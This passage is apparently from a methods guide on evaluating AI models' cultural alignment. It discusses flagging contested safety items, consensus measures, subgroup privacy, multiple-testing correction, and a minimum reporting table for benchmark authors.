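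Saakyan and colleagues flag a safety item as culturally sensitive if one cultural group probably considers it unsafe and the others probably don't. They divide raters into four groups by which quarter of the Inglehart-Welzel map their country is in. For each group, they estimate the probability that a majority would call the item unsafe. Before counting ratings, they treat every possible share of the group calling it unsafe, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, so a few ratings can't produce complete certainty. For one comment about the Catholic Church, 0 of 8 raters in one group and 5 of 5 in another called it harmful. The probabilities of an "unsafe" majority are 0.2% and 98%, so the method flags the comment.

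The method flagged roughly 10% of items in most datasets, and about 3% with a stricter threshold. Some of these are probably false alarms. If two groups of three raters judge an item, and every rater has the same 30% chance of calling it unsafe, the method would still flag the item 17% of the time. Most of the datasets have more raters per item, which reduces the problem. Applying the method to randomly shuffled group labels would show how many flags come from chance. The method can also miss contested items, because it doesn't flag an item that two groups consider unsafe and two consider safe.

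A more basic check is whether a group has a shared answer at all. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) uses cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that calculates how closely each pair of respondents' answers match across a topic's questions, and then how much of this agreement one common pattern can explain. The paper compares people in ten countries with ten models. On corruption, the models' consensus answers matched people's on at least 80% of questions, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. On happiness in the less ethnically diverse countries, the models agreed with one another less than people did.

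The method's consensus answer is a poor reference point for a benchmark because it gives less weight to people who disagree with the common pattern. The method is more useful for identifying topics that may not have a single answer.

Items flagged as contested should stay in the benchmark. Deleting them, as NaVAB's filter does with conflicting statements, would remove the disagreement that the flags are meant to reveal. Reporting separate scores for contested and uncontested items shows whether a model does well only on the uncontested ones.

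### Privacy, false alarms, stereotypes and rankings

Detailed subgroup results can compromise participants' privacy. PRISM has only one participant living in Kuwait, so a "Kuwait" row would show one person's preferences. Leaving out the row may not help if a reader can subtract the other countries from a published total. Saakyan and colleagues also warn that collecting more data about raters makes it easier to identify them. A minimum subgroup size, such as the 30 that Tan and colleagues require, reduces both the privacy risk and the noise in the results. If an author merges small groups, the documentation should name each one.

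Testing many subgroups produces false alarms. Rastogi and colleagues tested whether members of 41 overlapping demographic groups agreed more with one another than with outsiders. Twelve groups showed a significant difference at the usual 5% level, though chance alone would produce about two. After a correction for multiple testing, only three remained significant: Black raters as a whole, Black millennials and Black members of Generation Z.

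They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with a threshold of 0.05 × k ÷ (number of tests). It accepts every result up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to about 5%, but the procedure misses some real differences as a result.

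Subgroup labels can also encourage stereotypes. Country A averages 2 and country B averages 3, but if we pick one person from each at random, the person from A gives the same answer or a higher one 35% of the time. Someone who sees only the averages may expect everyone from A to give a lower answer, so publishing such overlaps makes the averages harder to misuse. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that a good group-level score doesn't show whether a model has reduced everyone in the group to one demographic prototype. Subgroup scores have the same weakness on a smaller scale, so benchmarks need to report the spread within each subgroup too.

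A leaderboard still needs a number to sort by. *HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark, combines several gaps into one score. For its legal test, it averages accuracy gaps by state, gender and age, then rates each model relative to the others. A model with an average gap gets 0.5, however large that gap is, and adding another model can change every model's score. Sorting by the average subgroup score, with the lowest subgroup score in the next column, would be simpler and wouldn't depend on which other models are included. In the example, the sorting score would be 0.83 instead of the pooled 1.0. Two models whose intervals overlap substantially should share a rank unless a direct comparison separates them.

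### A minimum reporting table

Even complete statistics are hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know what respondents were asked to judge. In DIVE, people rated how harmful an image was to them and how harmful others would find it. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater for personal harm, and a 53% chance for harm to others, where 50% would mean no difference. Asking about harm to others instead of personal harm thus reduced the gap between the groups by more than half.

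Ratings of model replies may not measure values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons PRISM participants gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

The table below lists what a benchmark's author should report at minimum. The last column uses the invented region as an example and assumes a survey of 1,000 people per country. Authors who rely on a few annotators per country can't complete every row, but writing "unknown" would still show readers what is missing. Some of the information can also go into a machine-readable file. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) has a field for annotators' demographic traits and demonstrates it with DICES.

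| What to report | Details | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target group | Who counts as a member, and how this was decided | Adult citizens of A, B and C |
| Perspective | People's own views, perceived community norms, or an outsider's judgment | Own views |
| Source | Dates, languages and dialects, and how people were selected | Random sample, 2026, local dialects |
| Sample | People per subgroup, weights, merged groups, and share without an answer | 1,000 per country, equal weights, none merged, 8% without an answer |
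| Scoring method | Reference point, formula, and number of model answers per question | Country means, distance ÷ 4, 100 answers |
| Overall scores | Pooled-mean score and average subgroup score | 1.00 and 0.83 |
| Distribution score | Distance measure and result | Wasserstein, 0.75 |
| Subgroup scores | Each with a 95% interval | A and C: 0.735–0.765; B: 0.985–1.00 |
| Worst subgroup and spread | Lowest score and normalized range | 0.75 (A and C), 0.25 |
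| Variance between subgroups | Share for each division tested | 0.40 by country |
| Human baseline | One half of a subgroup scored against the other | 0.99 in each country |
| Contested items | Rule, number flagged, and score on those items | Different most common answers, 1 of 1, 0.83 |
| Comparisons | Number of tests and correction used | 3, Benjamini-Hochberg |
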